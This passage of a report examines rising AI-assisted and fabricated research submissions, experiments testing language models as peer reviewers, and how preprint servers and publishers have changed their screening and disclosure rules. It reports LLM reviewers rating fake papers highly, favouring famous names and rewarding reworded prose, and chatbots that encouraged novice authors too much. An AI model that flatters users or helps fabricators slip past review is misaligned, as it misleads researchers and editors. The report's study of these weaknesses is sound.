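Other journals report increases similar to or larger than those at *Organization Science*. Meijer and Webster (2026), in *An Explosion of Submissions*, wrote that manuscripts at *Information Polity*, a journal about government and technology, had more than doubled since 2023. They first took this as a sign that the journal was becoming more attractive. According to Belshaw (2026), in *What we talk about when we talk about LLM-assisted journal articles*, the education journal *Learning, Media and Technology* received about 300 manuscripts a year five years ago and 1,300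 last year, and expects more than 2,000 in 2026. Growth at the *American Journal of Political Science* has been much slower. Editors who see the largest increases have more reason to write about them, so these cases probably overstate typical growth.

Hansen (2026), in *The Pressure Point*, reported that ScholarOne, the submission system that *Organization Science* and many other journals use, received 3.86 million submissions across all subjects in 2025, up 7% on the previous year. Submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were 33% higher than in the same quarter of 2025. That rate may not hold for the whole year. Josh Dahl, who runs ScholarOne, put first-quarter growth in 2025 at 17%, but growth for that full year was only 7%.

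Dahl found the fastest growth at the smallest journals. Those that had received fewer than 15 manuscripts a quarter in 2025 received 81% more in early 2026, while those that had received more than 1,500 received 20% more. Part of this difference may be statistical, because any group of journals chosen for having few submissions will include some that had an unusually slow period and then recovered. Dahl said the figures could reflect either healthy growth or quick AI-assisted papers aimed at journals with little capacity to screen them. Small journals often have part-time editors and hardly any staff.

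Editors desk-rejected 2.49 manuscripts for every one they accepted in 2025, up from 1.69 in 2022. This increase fits the pattern at *Organization Science*, although a journal short of reviewers may also desk-reject papers it would once have sent out for review.

### Running out of reviewers

The shortage of reviewers began before ChatGPT and has become worse. Researchers accepted 43% of the review invitations they received through ScholarOne in 2018 but only 22% in 2024, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026). Editors now send about 4.5 invitations for each review they get. The pool of reviewers grew 54% over roughly the same period, but the number of invitations more than doubled. Twice as many invitations at half the acceptance rate produce about the same number of reviews, so most of the extra invitations seem to have been declined.

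For every 100 invitations to review, editors spend a combined 407 days waiting for people who decline or never answer, according to Silverchair, the company that owns ScholarOne. Silverchair blames poor targeting as much as a lack of willing people, and found that editors do best when they invite someone they already have a relationship with. Participants in Neyazi's workshop similarly concluded that journals keep asking the same well-known scholars and rarely invite capable researchers at smaller institutions or in poorer countries.

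More reviewers would help, but a journal can't recruit and train them as quickly as authors can now produce manuscripts. In *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, Turner (2026) described a case from outside the social sciences. In December, a journal rejected his team's paper before any reviewer had read it, because submissions had risen dramatically and its "current reviewing capacity" could not keep up. Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for a single journal in the previous six months.

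## Whether language models can spot fake economics papers

Journals that cannot find enough peer reviewers could have language models review manuscripts. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI agent wrote reports on three finance papers, each in under two minutes. That speed would be little help if the models recommended fake papers as readily as real ones. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) mixed fake economics papers with published ones and had four models review them all.

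### 1,100 real papers and 120 fakes

The researchers downloaded ten recent articles from each of 100 economics journals in a ranking by RePEc, a database of economics research. The journals ranged from *Econometrica*, at the top, to specialist titles such as the *Journal of Wine Economics*. Another 100 articles came from ten paid open-access journals outside the ranking. Six language models then each wrote five fake papers in each of four fields. The fakes averaged about 1,400 words, compared with roughly 12,000 for a typical article in the sample.

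The researchers removed author and journal names and gave the full texts to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 and LLaMA 3.3. Each model acted as a reviewer for one of the top five economics journals and chose a decision from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is). It also scored the paper's originality, rigour, scope and impact, and how likely it was that AI had written the text. The researchers ran everything three times, which produced 29,280 evaluations.

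These figures are from the April 2025 version. The original, which Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025) released that January, reported 27,090 evaluations of 9,030 submissions. But those submissions were only 30 papers, three of them fake, each presented under about 300 combinations of author and university. A single model, GPT-4o mini, reviewed them and struggled to tell the fakes from articles in top journals. Lu and colleagues list a later version, with a new title, as forthcoming in *Economica*.

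### Good journals, weak journals and fakes

All four models gave higher ratings to papers from higher-ranked journals. Papers from unranked journals scored about 0.8 to 1.2 points lower than those from the top 25 journals. The gap between the top and bottom of the ranking was much smaller.

An editor could use such ratings to sort manuscripts, but not to decide which to accept. LLaMA's ratings averaged 5.72 out of 6, so a top-five journal that followed them would have published nearly everything with hardly any changes. Even GPT's ratings, the lowest of any model's, averaged 3.69, between a major and a minor revision.

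The models might have recognised some of the papers. The published versions appeared after the models' training data ended, but economists often circulate drafts for years before publication. One check counts against this explanation. When the researchers gave Gemma only 1% of each text, its ratings barely varied with journal rank, though a model that had memorised the papers might have needed only the title. The test used articles that had already been reviewed and edited, so it doesn't show how well the models would sort raw submissions.

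The models overrated the fake papers. Claude, Gemma and LLaMA rated them about the same as papers from the bottom quarter of the ranked journals, or slightly lower, but generally above genuine research from the unranked journals. GPT rated them about half a point higher than papers from the top 25 journals.

GPT's result is less alarming than it sounds, because the fakes probably would not have beaten the top journals if the researchers hadn't adjusted the ratings for length. GPT tended to rate longer papers higher, so the adjustment raised the ratings of the short fakes relative to longer papers. In the researchers' second experiment, the difference between 1,400 and 12,000 words accounted for about 0.7 points in GPT's ratings.

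GPT was the best of the four models at recognising AI writing, giving the fakes much higher scores for AI authorship than any group of published papers. Gemma gave its highest AI authorship scores to the human-written papers from unranked journals, apparently mistaking weak writing for machine writing. The researchers therefore suggested combining Gemma's quality ratings with GPT's scores for AI authorship. They reported differences in average scores but not the share of fakes an editor would catch this way.

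As with AI-text detectors, a high score for AI authorship doesn't mean that a study is invented. AI authorship and fabrication coincided in this sample only because models had written all the fakes and the researchers treated the published papers as human work.

The fakes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models used to write them, received the highest ratings and were the hardest to recognise. All the models in the experiment are now old. Newer models may be better reviewers, but the fakes would also be harder to spot than the experiment's 1,400-word texts, such as the full-length papers with real data and working code that agents now produce.

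### The effect of a famous name

Many economics journals let reviewers see who wrote a paper. To test whether this information affects language models, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 330 of the published papers and made 27 versions of each. One was anonymous, six carried the name of a university, and 20 carried an author's name. Half of the author names belonged to leading economists and half were randomly generated.

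The table shows how much each change moved the rating on the six-point scale, compared with the anonymous version. Figures in parentheses were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Added to the paper | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 | LLaMA 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading male economist | +0.39 | (+0.03) | +0.40 | +0.23 |
| Leading female economist | +0.29 | (−0.04) | +0.35 | +0.18 |
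| Random male name | +0.09 | (−0.05) | (+0.01) | (+0.03) |
| Random female name | +0.10 | −0.08 | (+0.03) | (+0.04) |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Chulalongkorn University, Thailand | (+0.03) | −0.15 | −0.08 | (−0.02) |

GPT's scores were 0.30 points higher when the journal was in the top 25 rather than ranked 51st to 75th, and a famous man's name raised them by more than that. Famous universities affected Claude's scores, but famous names did not. *Prestige over Merit* (2025), an audit covering the physical, biological and social sciences, found a similar bias in simulated editors and reviewers, which were more likely to reject the same paper when it came from a less prestigious institution.

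Human reviewers have this bias too. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which 3,300 potential reviewers received a finance manuscript by a Nobel laureate and a little-known co-author. Among reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 65% of those who saw only the co-author's. The two experiments measured different things, so we can't tell whether people or models are more biased.

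Editors can avoid most of the problem by removing authors' names before a model reads the paper. This matters especially for fakes because some fraudsters already put real professors' names on invented papers, and a reviewer that gives extra credit for a famous name would reward this.

### Correct and clear, but not important

In a later test, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o review 276 papers presented at finance meetings in 2024, then checked which ones the top three finance journals published within two years. Papers that scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to be published, an increase of 2.9 percentage points relative to an average of 6.5%. Only 18 of the papers were published, so the estimate is rough. GPT-4o probably hadn't memorized the outcomes, because its training data ended before the meetings. When asked about each paper's publication status, it responded that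 it did not know for 90% of them.

The model's scores for correctness and clear writing helped predict publication, but its scores for originality and significance did not. Giving it a referee guide that stresses importance made no difference, and GPT-5 showed the same pattern. Lu and colleagues concluded that a model can help with the technical check, while people should judge a paper's contribution.

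A competent fabricator can describe a sound research design in clear prose, so an invented study may score well on the qualities the model judges best. A mass-produced paper may also be correct and clear, and the model had no useful information about whether the paper added anything new.

Other evidence is more favourable to LLM reviewers. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 Pro with experts whom The Unjournal, an open evaluation platform, pays to assess working papers in economics and social science. An earlier version, whose authors include Pacchiardi and Zhang (2026), tested six models. On several criteria, the best often agreed with the experts nearly as much as one could expect, given how much the experts disagreed with each other. But matching an expert's rating of a paper is a different task from noticing that its data are invented, which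 experts often fail to do.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), LLM reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated computer science papers, even though they often flagged integrity concerns. An editor who looked only at the scores would have missed those warnings.

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) studied reviews from ICLR, a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. When one accepted and one rejected paper were picked at random, the accepted paper scored higher about 82% of the time in human reviews and about 71% of the time in AI-generated reviews. Part of the gap may arise because a typical paper had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of more scores is more reliable. Ananya (2026) covered AI tools for vetting research in a Science News article,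 *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*.

Baumann and colleagues also had AI agents review 60 of the conference's papers. The agents' scores correlated much more with each other (0.49) than with human scores (0.15). GPT's scores averaged 7.3 out of 10 and Claude's 6.1, compared with 4.3 from people. The agents also reused the same questions. Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers included the phrase "how does the method handle", whereas the most common human phrases appeared in fewer than 1%. Rewriting a paper's prose without improving the research could also raise its AI scores.

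Extra reviewers help less if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose three people each have a 70% chance of missing a fake, and they judge independently. The chance that all three miss it is 0.7³, or about 34%. If a journal instead runs one model with the same miss rate three times, and the model misses the same kind of fake each time, the chance stays close to 70%.

### What a text can't reveal

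A reviewer who sees only a manuscript's text can judge whether the study is plausible, but not whether it took place. Suppose two manuscripts are identical word for word, but one author interviewed 200 shopkeepers and the other invented them. The reviewer, however skilled or fast, has to give both manuscripts the same verdict.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues' own model of an editor's decision makes the limit precise. Each paper receives a score, and the editor desk-rejects it if the score is below a threshold *t*. The expected loss from mistakes is

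c₁ × π × Φ((t − μ₁)/σ) + c₂ × (1 − π) × [1 − Φ((t − μ₀)/σ)]

Here π is the share of good papers, c₁ is the loss from rejecting a good one, and c₂ is the loss from letting a bad one through. Good papers have an average score of μ₁ and bad ones μ₀, with the same spread σ. Φ gives the probability that a value from a standard bell curve falls below a given point.

The editor's accuracy depends on the separation between the two groups, (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ. If the separation is 1 and the threshold is halfway between the averages, the editor rejects 31% of the good papers and accepts 31% of the bad ones. At a separation of 2, both figures fall to 16%. Pataranutaporn and colleagues argued that language models would reduce the loss by separating papers better than hurried editors do, but no editors took part in their experiment, so they assumed this advantage.

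If invented studies read exactly like real ones, a language model can't tell them apart from the text alone. A threshold that lets through 80% of the real studies also lets through 80% of the fakes. Even a better model would need information from outside the text, such as the survey company's log or the interview recordings.

Most fakes have flaws, which may include impossible averages, references to works that do not exist, or events that never happened. An LLM reviewer can find some of these, and may check for them more thoroughly than a tired human reviewer. But its success depends on the fabricator making mistakes, and the fabricator can use the same models to look for them before submitting.

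### Checks that people can verify

Language models are more useful when they give an editor something specific to look up than when they produce a score. Baumann and colleagues, who oppose AI-written reviews, accept that models may be suitable for finding formatting errors or invented references, because a person can quickly confirm the result. A model that can run code could also recalculate the percentages in a table, check whether each average is possible, and compare the sample size in the abstract with the one in the data file.

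Some journals and conferences already use AI in this limited way. According to Lu and colleagues, *Econometrica* uses an AI tool to check conditionally accepted papers for technical problems and unclear writing, but not to judge their contribution. AAAI, a large AI conference, added AI reviews without scores to its human reviews for 2026. Baumann and colleagues report that participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. Participants also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own.

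Code and data offer more to check than prose does. Schwartz and colleagues used a language model to flag discrepancies in published economics articles, and each one gave a person a specific place to look. Such a check needs the author's files, which many journals request only after deciding to accept a paper. Several leading journals also forbid reviewers from uploading manuscripts to public AI tools, so those journals would have to run the check themselves.

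Models have had more trouble finding errors in mathematical arguments. Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026) quotes the economist Alexis Akira Toda, who gave several models four published theory papers with known errors. ChatGPT Pro did best and occasionally constructed counterexamples, but no model found a true error without substantial human guidance. Toda still argued that a competent person working with a leading model could outperform current peer review. The result dates from June, and models have improved quickly at mathematics since then, so newer ones may need less guidance.

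False alarms limit how much editors can rely on any of these tools. Baumann and colleagues cite error-detection systems with false positive rates as high as 35%. They think such systems can help authors check their own manuscripts but should be more precise before they influence reviewers.

A model can still help an editor who already has doubts about a paper, as Claude did with the manuscript about the Ottoman election. Koyama could find the odd variables in the regressions and judge them without taking Claude's word for it.

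## How SocArXiv and other preprint servers responded

A journal editor who doubts a manuscript can hold it back for as long as the checks take. Preprint servers promise to post papers within days, and their moderators don't assess the quality of the research. They also have more papers to handle. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) found that researchers who adopted language models posted 36% more papers on arXiv than those who did not, and that the gains on bioRxiv and SSRN were larger. Some of the difference may be because the researchers who adopted the models had more to write up anyway.

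### From "accept almost everything" to a pause

SocArXiv is a free server for social science papers, run by volunteers. Opening an account required only a working email address. Moderators used to check whether a paper was scholarly, covered a suitable subject, named the right authors and was in a language they could read, but they did not evaluate the research. In May 2021 they accepted a paper claiming that medical kits containing the drug ivermectin had kept COVID-19 patients in Mexico City out of hospital. SocArXiv later said that it did not consider the paper reliable, but by then readers had downloaded it almost 10,000 times, and the server had no policy for removing it.

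SocArXiv accepted 3,162 new papers in 2025, 20% more than in 2024. It has no figures for total submissions, but it reported a much higher rejection rate than in the past, so the moderators' work must have grown by more than 20%. The moderators had also started checking every revised version of a paper. They had no software to sort papers by subject, so all of them looked at everything.

In September 2025 SocArXiv began requiring the person submitting a paper to have an ORCID, a persistent identifier for researchers, under the name on the paper. SocArXiv acknowledged that this was not foolproof, since it checked only that the account existed, but thought the rule would slow down scammers and expose pseudonyms. It also stopped taking papers in the arts and humanities. A lot of the junk was about religion, philosophy and languages, subjects none of the moderators specialised in.

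That November SocArXiv paused submissions about AI for 90 days. It made exceptions for papers that a peer-reviewed journal had accepted and, case by case, for empirical research on AI in society, such as a study of how AI affects workers in an organisation. The pause covered only papers about AI, so someone could still submit a machine-written paper about housing, but not an essay they had written themselves on the future of AI. SocArXiv defined the pause by topic because a moderator can recognise a topic much faster than a machine-written text. Philip Cohen, the server's director, wrote that the pause also gave the team time to draft a policy.

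### The March 2026 policy

SocArXiv's *AI Policy* (2026), dated 8 March, describes a continuing shift away from the earlier "accept almost everything" approach. These are its main rules on the use of language models:

| Use | Rule |
|---|---|
| Translation | Allowed, though moderators may ask for the original |
| Literature searches, generating and organising ideas | Allowed if the paper reports original research and the author confirms thorough supervision |
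| Copy-editing, formatting and dictation | Allowed |
| Content or data analysis | Allowed |
| Generated text used word for word | Forbidden |
| Fake human-subject data, including simulated samples | Forbidden |
| A model as co-author or "interviewee" | Forbidden |
| Output that the author has not thoroughly checked | Forbidden |
| A whole paper with no human part beyond the prompts | Forbidden |

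Authors must disclose and document the permitted uses, and moderators can reject a paper if the disclosure is missing or implausible. The rule on simulated samples makes no exception for openly labelled ones, so it appears to exclude honest "silicon sample" research as well as invented surveys.

SocArXiv does not welcome some kinds of paper, whoever wrote them. These include superficial "proposed framework" papers with big claims, and overviews of earlier research that resemble undergraduate coursework. SocArXiv may make exceptions for peer-reviewed work or after an appeal.

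Moderators look for warning signs, such as a grand theory with fanciful equations, many short sections full of bullet points, untestable claims, or a long description of methods with no results. These signs help identify the carelessly generated theory papers that SocArXiv receives in large numbers. But a fabricated survey written in ordinary prose might show none of them, and neither might most of the finance and policy papers that AI agents now produce from real data.

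A moderator can put a doubtful paper on hold and continue with papers that look more like a person wrote them. SocArXiv bans authors for fraud, plagiarism, abuse, misrepresentation or repeated violations. Under its general *Moderation Policy* (2025), a ban for fraud is permanent, but the author can appeal.

### A dull paper with an honest disclosure

While SocArXiv was still working on the policy, Cohen described a submission that the server would have accepted a few years earlier. The paper was coherent but boring and unoriginal, with a thin literature review. Its statistical models seemed competent, and its references and quotations appeared real. At the end, the author disclosed using several AI tools to write code, search the literature, advise on statistics and draft almost all of the text. The author claimed to have chosen the question, theory and variables, interpreted the results,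 and verified every citation and statement about the data. The code was public.

Cohen would probably have accepted a paper that used AI only for the code, or only for the literature search or the language. This author used it for all three and for the first draft. Cohen was not persuaded by the argument that any use of language models is unethical because developers train them on other people's work without attribution. In Cohen's view, everyone learns from others without citing everything they have read.

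A stronger reason to reject the paper was the risk that models would learn from machine-written research and then generate more of it. SocArXiv is an attractive source of training text because it is free, and it gives unreviewed papers a DOI and other marks of scholarly legitimacy.

There were also practical reasons to accept the paper. Cohen expected SocArXiv to lose any arms race with AI companies, and to waste time and money that should go to helping researchers share their work. Most readers arrive through a link to a particular paper, so a bad paper elsewhere on the site does them little harm. Cohen thought accepting bad work might be more practical than rejecting it, unless the volume became unmanageable.

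The policy SocArXiv adopted forbids using generated text word for word, so it would exclude this paper. The evidence against the paper would be its author's disclosure. Without that, moderators would have seen a competent paper with real references and public code, and might well have accepted it. The rule therefore gives less scrupulous authors a reason not to disclose that they used generated text.

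SocArXiv can't verify disclosures, and Cohen had already warned that chatbots read published rules and will help authors pretend to comply with them. The final policy repeats the concern. It says that its rules will probably end up in training data and that models may then produce papers that follow them exactly.

If the disclosure was true, the paper was neither fabricated nor obviously mass-produced. The best argument for excluding it is that although one such paper would hardly matter, thousands would use up the volunteer moderators' time, and a moderator can't tell from one manuscript how many more are coming.

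### arXiv's bans and limits

arXiv, which mainly serves physics, mathematics and computing, began with rules that did not require anyone to identify AI text. In October 2025 its computer science section announced that it would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review (*Attention Authors* (2025)). In January 2026 arXiv started requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing one, as Gault (2026) reported. Previously an academic email address had been enough.

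In May, Thomas Dietterich, who chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. His examples, quoted by 404 Media, included references to works that do not exist, a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes, and a note telling the author to fill in a table with real numbers from the experiments. A section chair has to confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal, according to The Next Web.

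Dietterich said that after the ban, authors could post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue had accepted. In July arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder version to the CERN Courier (2026), in which this condition would apply in "a number of cases", depending on the offence, and typically end after three papers. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed.

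The ban covers much less than SocArXiv's policy. It would not apply to Cohen's test case if the author had checked everything, though arXiv might still find the paper too slight to post. It also would not cover an invented study whose author has proofread it. But the ban is easier to enforce, because a moderator can show that a reference does not exist, while SocArXiv's rule against generated text is hard to enforce unless the author admits to breaking it. AI-text detectors would not prove that a model wrote a paper, because they also flag human writing that a model has lightly edited.

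Even a ban based on clear evidence takes work to enforce. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), the research integrity specialist Reese Richardson said that thousands of papers with nonexistent references probably reach arXiv every year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursued only a few cases, authors would have little reason to start checking their references. Anna Abalkina, who studies paper mills, was more positive about the ban because research integrity has many rules but few ways to enforce them.

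Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each submitter to two papers a month and three active submissions at a time. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) called the limit a stopgap. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, which produced almost 9,000 support tickets. Under the limit, one person would need almost 16 years to post the 380 papers that Novy-Marx and Velikov's finance pipeline generated in half a day.

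Even if every arXiv author had adopted a language model in those two years, the 36% productivity gain would not explain the near doubling of submissions. Newer tools may have a larger effect, and many of the papers come from people who had not posted before. An article by the research institute Data & Society attributed the surge primarily to new submitters who had learned within minutes to produce something that looks like a research paper. Some of them had acted in good faith after a chatbot encouraged them too much. Dietterich instead blamed a relatively small proportion of authors who submit many low-quality papers. Both explanations may be right, but a limit on submissions per person works only against the authors Dietterich described.

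Avasthi (2026) objected that rejected papers count towards the limit, and that moderators' free time now determines how much science enters the record. Avasthi argued that people working with agents and laboratory automation can get from a question to a result in days, and that their work is still human science if they choose the questions and judge the results. The limit does hold back a few very productive researchers, but Dietterich said that under the old system the flood of submissions was delaying good papers by days or weeks.

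### PsyArXiv and SSRN

PsyArXiv, the main preprint server for psychology, used to publish papers immediately and moderate them afterwards. On 19 August 2025 it began holding papers until a moderator had approved them. The Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, which maintains the server, explained on its blog that each paper had been getting a DOI as soon as it went online (SIPS, 2025). PsyArXiv then had to pay for the DOI and keep a page for the paper permanently, even if it later removed the file. The society also said that junk papers damaged the server's reputation while they were online waiting for a moderator.

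The change also hid many legitimate preprints that had been online without a check. That September, SIPS reported that more than 100 moderators had cleared the backlog in about three weeks. PsyArXiv now aims to process each paper within 72 hours.

SSRN, which hosts over 1.5 million preprints, employs staff to screen submissions. It had the highest estimated rate of nonexistent references in the large audit of preprint servers. *How has research integrity impacted preprints on SSRN?* (2026) lists what SSRN's integrity team looks for, including falsified data, undisclosed AI use, false authorship and papers from paper mills. SSRN doesn't give detailed reasons when it rejects papers it considers suspicious.

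SSRN's rules on writing are looser than SocArXiv's. *What is SSRN's Policy on the Use of Generative AI by Authors?* (2026) permits help with language, structure, translation and literature searches, and requires authors to disclose anything beyond basic corrections to spelling, grammar and punctuation. It bars authors from including invented data or references and from presenting AI-generated content as original human scholarship. It does not specifically ban generated text that the author has disclosed and verified. SSRN might therefore accept Cohen's test case if it thought the author had contributed enough.

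SSRN and arXiv also treat published papers in opposite ways. arXiv accepts peer review elsewhere as evidence that a computer science review article deserves a place. Since at least April 2026, SSRN has refused previously published papers in computer science, engineering, healthcare and the life sciences because of predatory publishers and AI-generated submissions (*Can I submit a previously published paper to SSRN?* (2026)). It still accepts most published work in law, economics and finance. Authors can buy proof of "peer review" from predatory journals, which makes arXiv's evidence less reliable, but SSRN's refusal also keeps out papers from good journals.

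### Independent scholars and people writing in a second language

The new rules are hardest on people without a university post. SocArXiv said that a disproportionate share of its spam and AI-generated papers came from independent scholars, many of whom had no ORCID. Registering for an ORCID is fairly easy. Getting an arXiv endorsement is harder, because someone outside academia may not know any arXiv author, while a graduate student can ask a supervisor. Publishing in a journal first is harder still, since it can take a year or more, and requiring it removes the main benefit of a preprint server.

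Servers also differ in whether they explain rejections. SocArXiv gives a reason and has an appeal form, and it wants independent researchers to understand which standards they missed. SSRN gives no reason, which protects its methods from fraudsters but leaves honest authors unable to tell what to fix.

SocArXiv and SSRN both allow translation by AI, which helps people who write in a second language. SocArXiv's volunteers can also read papers in seven languages. But translation can be hard to distinguish from generation. An author who writes rough notes in Korean and asks a model for good English paragraphs is partly translating and partly generating. SocArXiv may ask for the original, so an author who wrote directly in imperfect English has reason to keep the early draft. *Fault Lines*, a paper on inequality in quantitative social science, argues that reputational penalties and double standards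 affect whose use of AI others consider legitimate. A moderator who judges by style and general impression could easily apply a double standard without noticing. None of the four servers has published rejection rates by country, language or employment, so outsiders can't check whether this happens.

### Whether the rules reduced the load

The only direct sign of a reduction comes from PsyArXiv, whose team reported just after the change in August 2025 that junk submissions were beginning to decline. Spammers may lose interest when their papers no longer appear immediately. SIPS (2026) reported that by January the new system had required substantially more of volunteers' time, but still considered the system necessary.

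In August 2026 PsyArXiv was receiving about 100 papers a day (SIPS). It asks each moderator for 30 minutes every two weeks. If 100 moderators do exactly that, they have about two minutes per paper, though some surely do more. In two minutes, a moderator can compare the names on a paper with those in the form, but can't look up references or question the data.

SocArXiv kept growing after it narrowed its scope. In the 30 days to 16 February 2026, during or just after the pause on AI topics, it accepted 355 new papers, a rate 37% above its 2025 average. SocArXiv hopes the increase reflects more human research. It has not published comparable figures since the March policy.

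arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of its limit, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, and the daily average rose by only 1%. One month is too short to judge the policy, and submissions might have grown faster without it. They are also only part of the burden. A rule that lets a moderator reject a paper in one minute instead of ten saves time even if the number of papers stays the same.

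A server may also reduce its load by sending authors elsewhere. SocArXiv directs humanities scholars to another archive, Knowledge Commons, and suggests that people with machine-written papers try aiXiv, which accepts them. Not everyone will follow these suggestions. SIPS's *What does a future archive of scientific psychology look like?* (2026), a conference session description, says that some general archives have closed because of AI-generated submissions, and that authors whose work fits no particular discipline are now trying PsyArXiv.

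## What publishers have changed

Publishers share a screening service, the STM Integrity Hub, to look for patterns such as the same manuscript being sent to several journals. Their trade association, the International Association of Scientific, Technical and Medical Publishers (STM), launched it in 2022. An editor sees only the manuscripts sent to one journal, so a fake sent to five publishers at once looks like any other submission. A paper mill can also try another journal after a rejection, just as an author can try another preprint server.

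### The STM Integrity Hub

The STM Integrity Hub runs new manuscripts through a set of programs that each check for a different warning sign. STM (2025) counted 15 programs, some of them from outside companies. Elsevier and Springer Nature also donated tools they had built for their own journals, according to *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (STM, 2026), a report on what publishers do against fraud. The Hub also compares submissions across publishers to find duplicates. It flags manuscripts but doesn't reject them; staff at each publisher review the flagged manuscripts and decide what to do.

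In May 2024 the Hub was screening more than 20,000 submissions a month, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Research Integrity Hub* (2024). By September 2025 it was screening 125,000 a month from more than 35 publishers, a rate of 1.5 million a year. Most submissions still do not go through the Hub, since the submission system ScholarOne alone received 3.86 million manuscripts in 2025.

Publishers using the Hub intercept about 1,000 suspected paper mill submissions a month, or 0.8% of those screened. That number comes from the participating publishers' own estimates, according to AIP Publishing, a physics publisher that joined. STM has not reported how many of the 1,000 turned out to be fake, or how many fakes got through. Publishers estimate that 2% of all submissions are fake. If that rate held for the manuscripts in the Hub, 2,500 fakes would arrive each month and the publishers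 would stop at most 40% of them, though the two estimates may not count the same things.

The Hub works best against people who reuse material, such as a mill that sends one manuscript to several journals and so leaves a pattern. With a language model, the mill could write a different version for each journal at almost no cost. A professor who invents a single survey also leaves no such pattern. Joris van Rossum, programme director at STM Solutions, which develops the Hub, has acknowledged part of this problem. According to Knowledgespeak, he said methods for detecting AI-generated content remain limited and publishers need broader collaboration to establish authenticity beyond the manuscript.

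Publishers' staff currently have to find a flaw in a fake paper, and better models leave fewer flaws. If authors instead had to show that their studies were real, they would need to supply something a text generator can't, such as a confirmed identity or a record held by a survey company. This would also add work for honest authors.

Some publishers have also changed when they screen manuscripts. One publisher interviewed for STM's report screens each manuscript on submission, after revision and before acceptance. The later checks could catch invented material that an author adds during revision and that reviewers may never read.

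The Hub is harder for small journals to use. According to STM's *Integrity Hub*, STM members can join automatically but other publishers have to apply, and all of them pay a fee based on the number of manuscripts they receive. Someone also has to investigate the manuscripts a screening tool flags, which is difficult for a journal with hardly any staff.

### Disclosure rules

Most publishers base their ethics rules on guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose members publish more than 14,500 journals. COPE (2023) stated that an AI tool cannot be an author, because it cannot take responsibility for the work. Authors must disclose which tool they used and how, and they are responsible for everything in the paper, including the parts a tool produced.

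The main social science publishers agree on authorship but differ on what authors should disclose. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* requires a declaration when a tool substantially changes sentence structure or the organisation of the text, but not for basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation. According to Digital Scholarship's *Taylor & Francis Issues Expanded Guidance on AI Application for Authors, Editors*, Taylor & Francis asks for a statement about any use of generative AI, giving the tool's name and version and explaining how and why the author used it.

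Sage allows authors to use "assistive" tools to improve the grammar, language or structure of their own writing without disclosing it, according to Enago's *SAGE AI Guidelines*. Authors must disclose their use of "generative" tools, according to a summary by the dental research association IADR. But the same chatbot can edit an author's text and generate new text, sometimes in the same answer. *Misleading AI guidance in psychological publishing*, a preprint about the rules of Sage and two psychology associations, argues that the distinction rests on oversimplified claims about language models.

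In September 2026, Springer Nature began basing its AI rules on how much risk a use introduces, according to *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance to support responsible AI*. Improving the language or cleaning data is relatively low-risk. Having a model suggest methods or help interpret results calls for more human oversight and transparency, and authors may not use AI to generate a paper's conclusions. The papers from the finance pipeline would break that last rule because a model wrote their conclusions.

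These differences may explain some of the confusion among authors. Heaton (2026) reported in *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* that Oxford University Press updated its guidelines on the same day, after a survey in which 74% of researchers were unclear about when to disclose AI use.

Few authors disclose that they used AI. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing*, He and Bu (2025) examined 5,114 leading journals and found that about 70% had an AI policy, nearly always one requiring disclosure. Wiley, Elsevier and Springer Nature all have such rules. He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or about one in 1,000, disclosed AI writing help. Two thirds of the 76 were in journals with a policy, which is roughly what one would expect if the policies made no difference.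 The estimated amount of AI-written text also grew equally fast in journals with and without a policy.

The figure of one in 1,000 probably understates compliance. He and Bu looked only at the methods and acknowledgements sections, while some journals collect disclosures in a cover letter or an online form. They also could not distinguish light editing, which many journals do not require authors to declare, from whole generated passages. Disclosure was also rising, and reached 0.43% of papers in early 2025. *What's changing in AI & research integrity* reports a separate analysis of BMJ Group's medical journals, in which 5.7% of authors disclosed AI use when required to. That rate is much higher, but still far below any plausible estimate of how many authors use these tools.

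A disclosure rule would do little against fabrication even if every honest author complied, because someone who invents a survey can also hide their use of AI. The rule does give editors a reason to ask questions. The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Detection to Disclosure* (2025), on a discussion held by COPE, advises editors who suspect undisclosed AI use to ask the authors about it in a neutral tone. This lets an honest author correct the disclosure statement, but the editor usually has no proof if a dishonest author denies using AI.

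### Checking who the authors are

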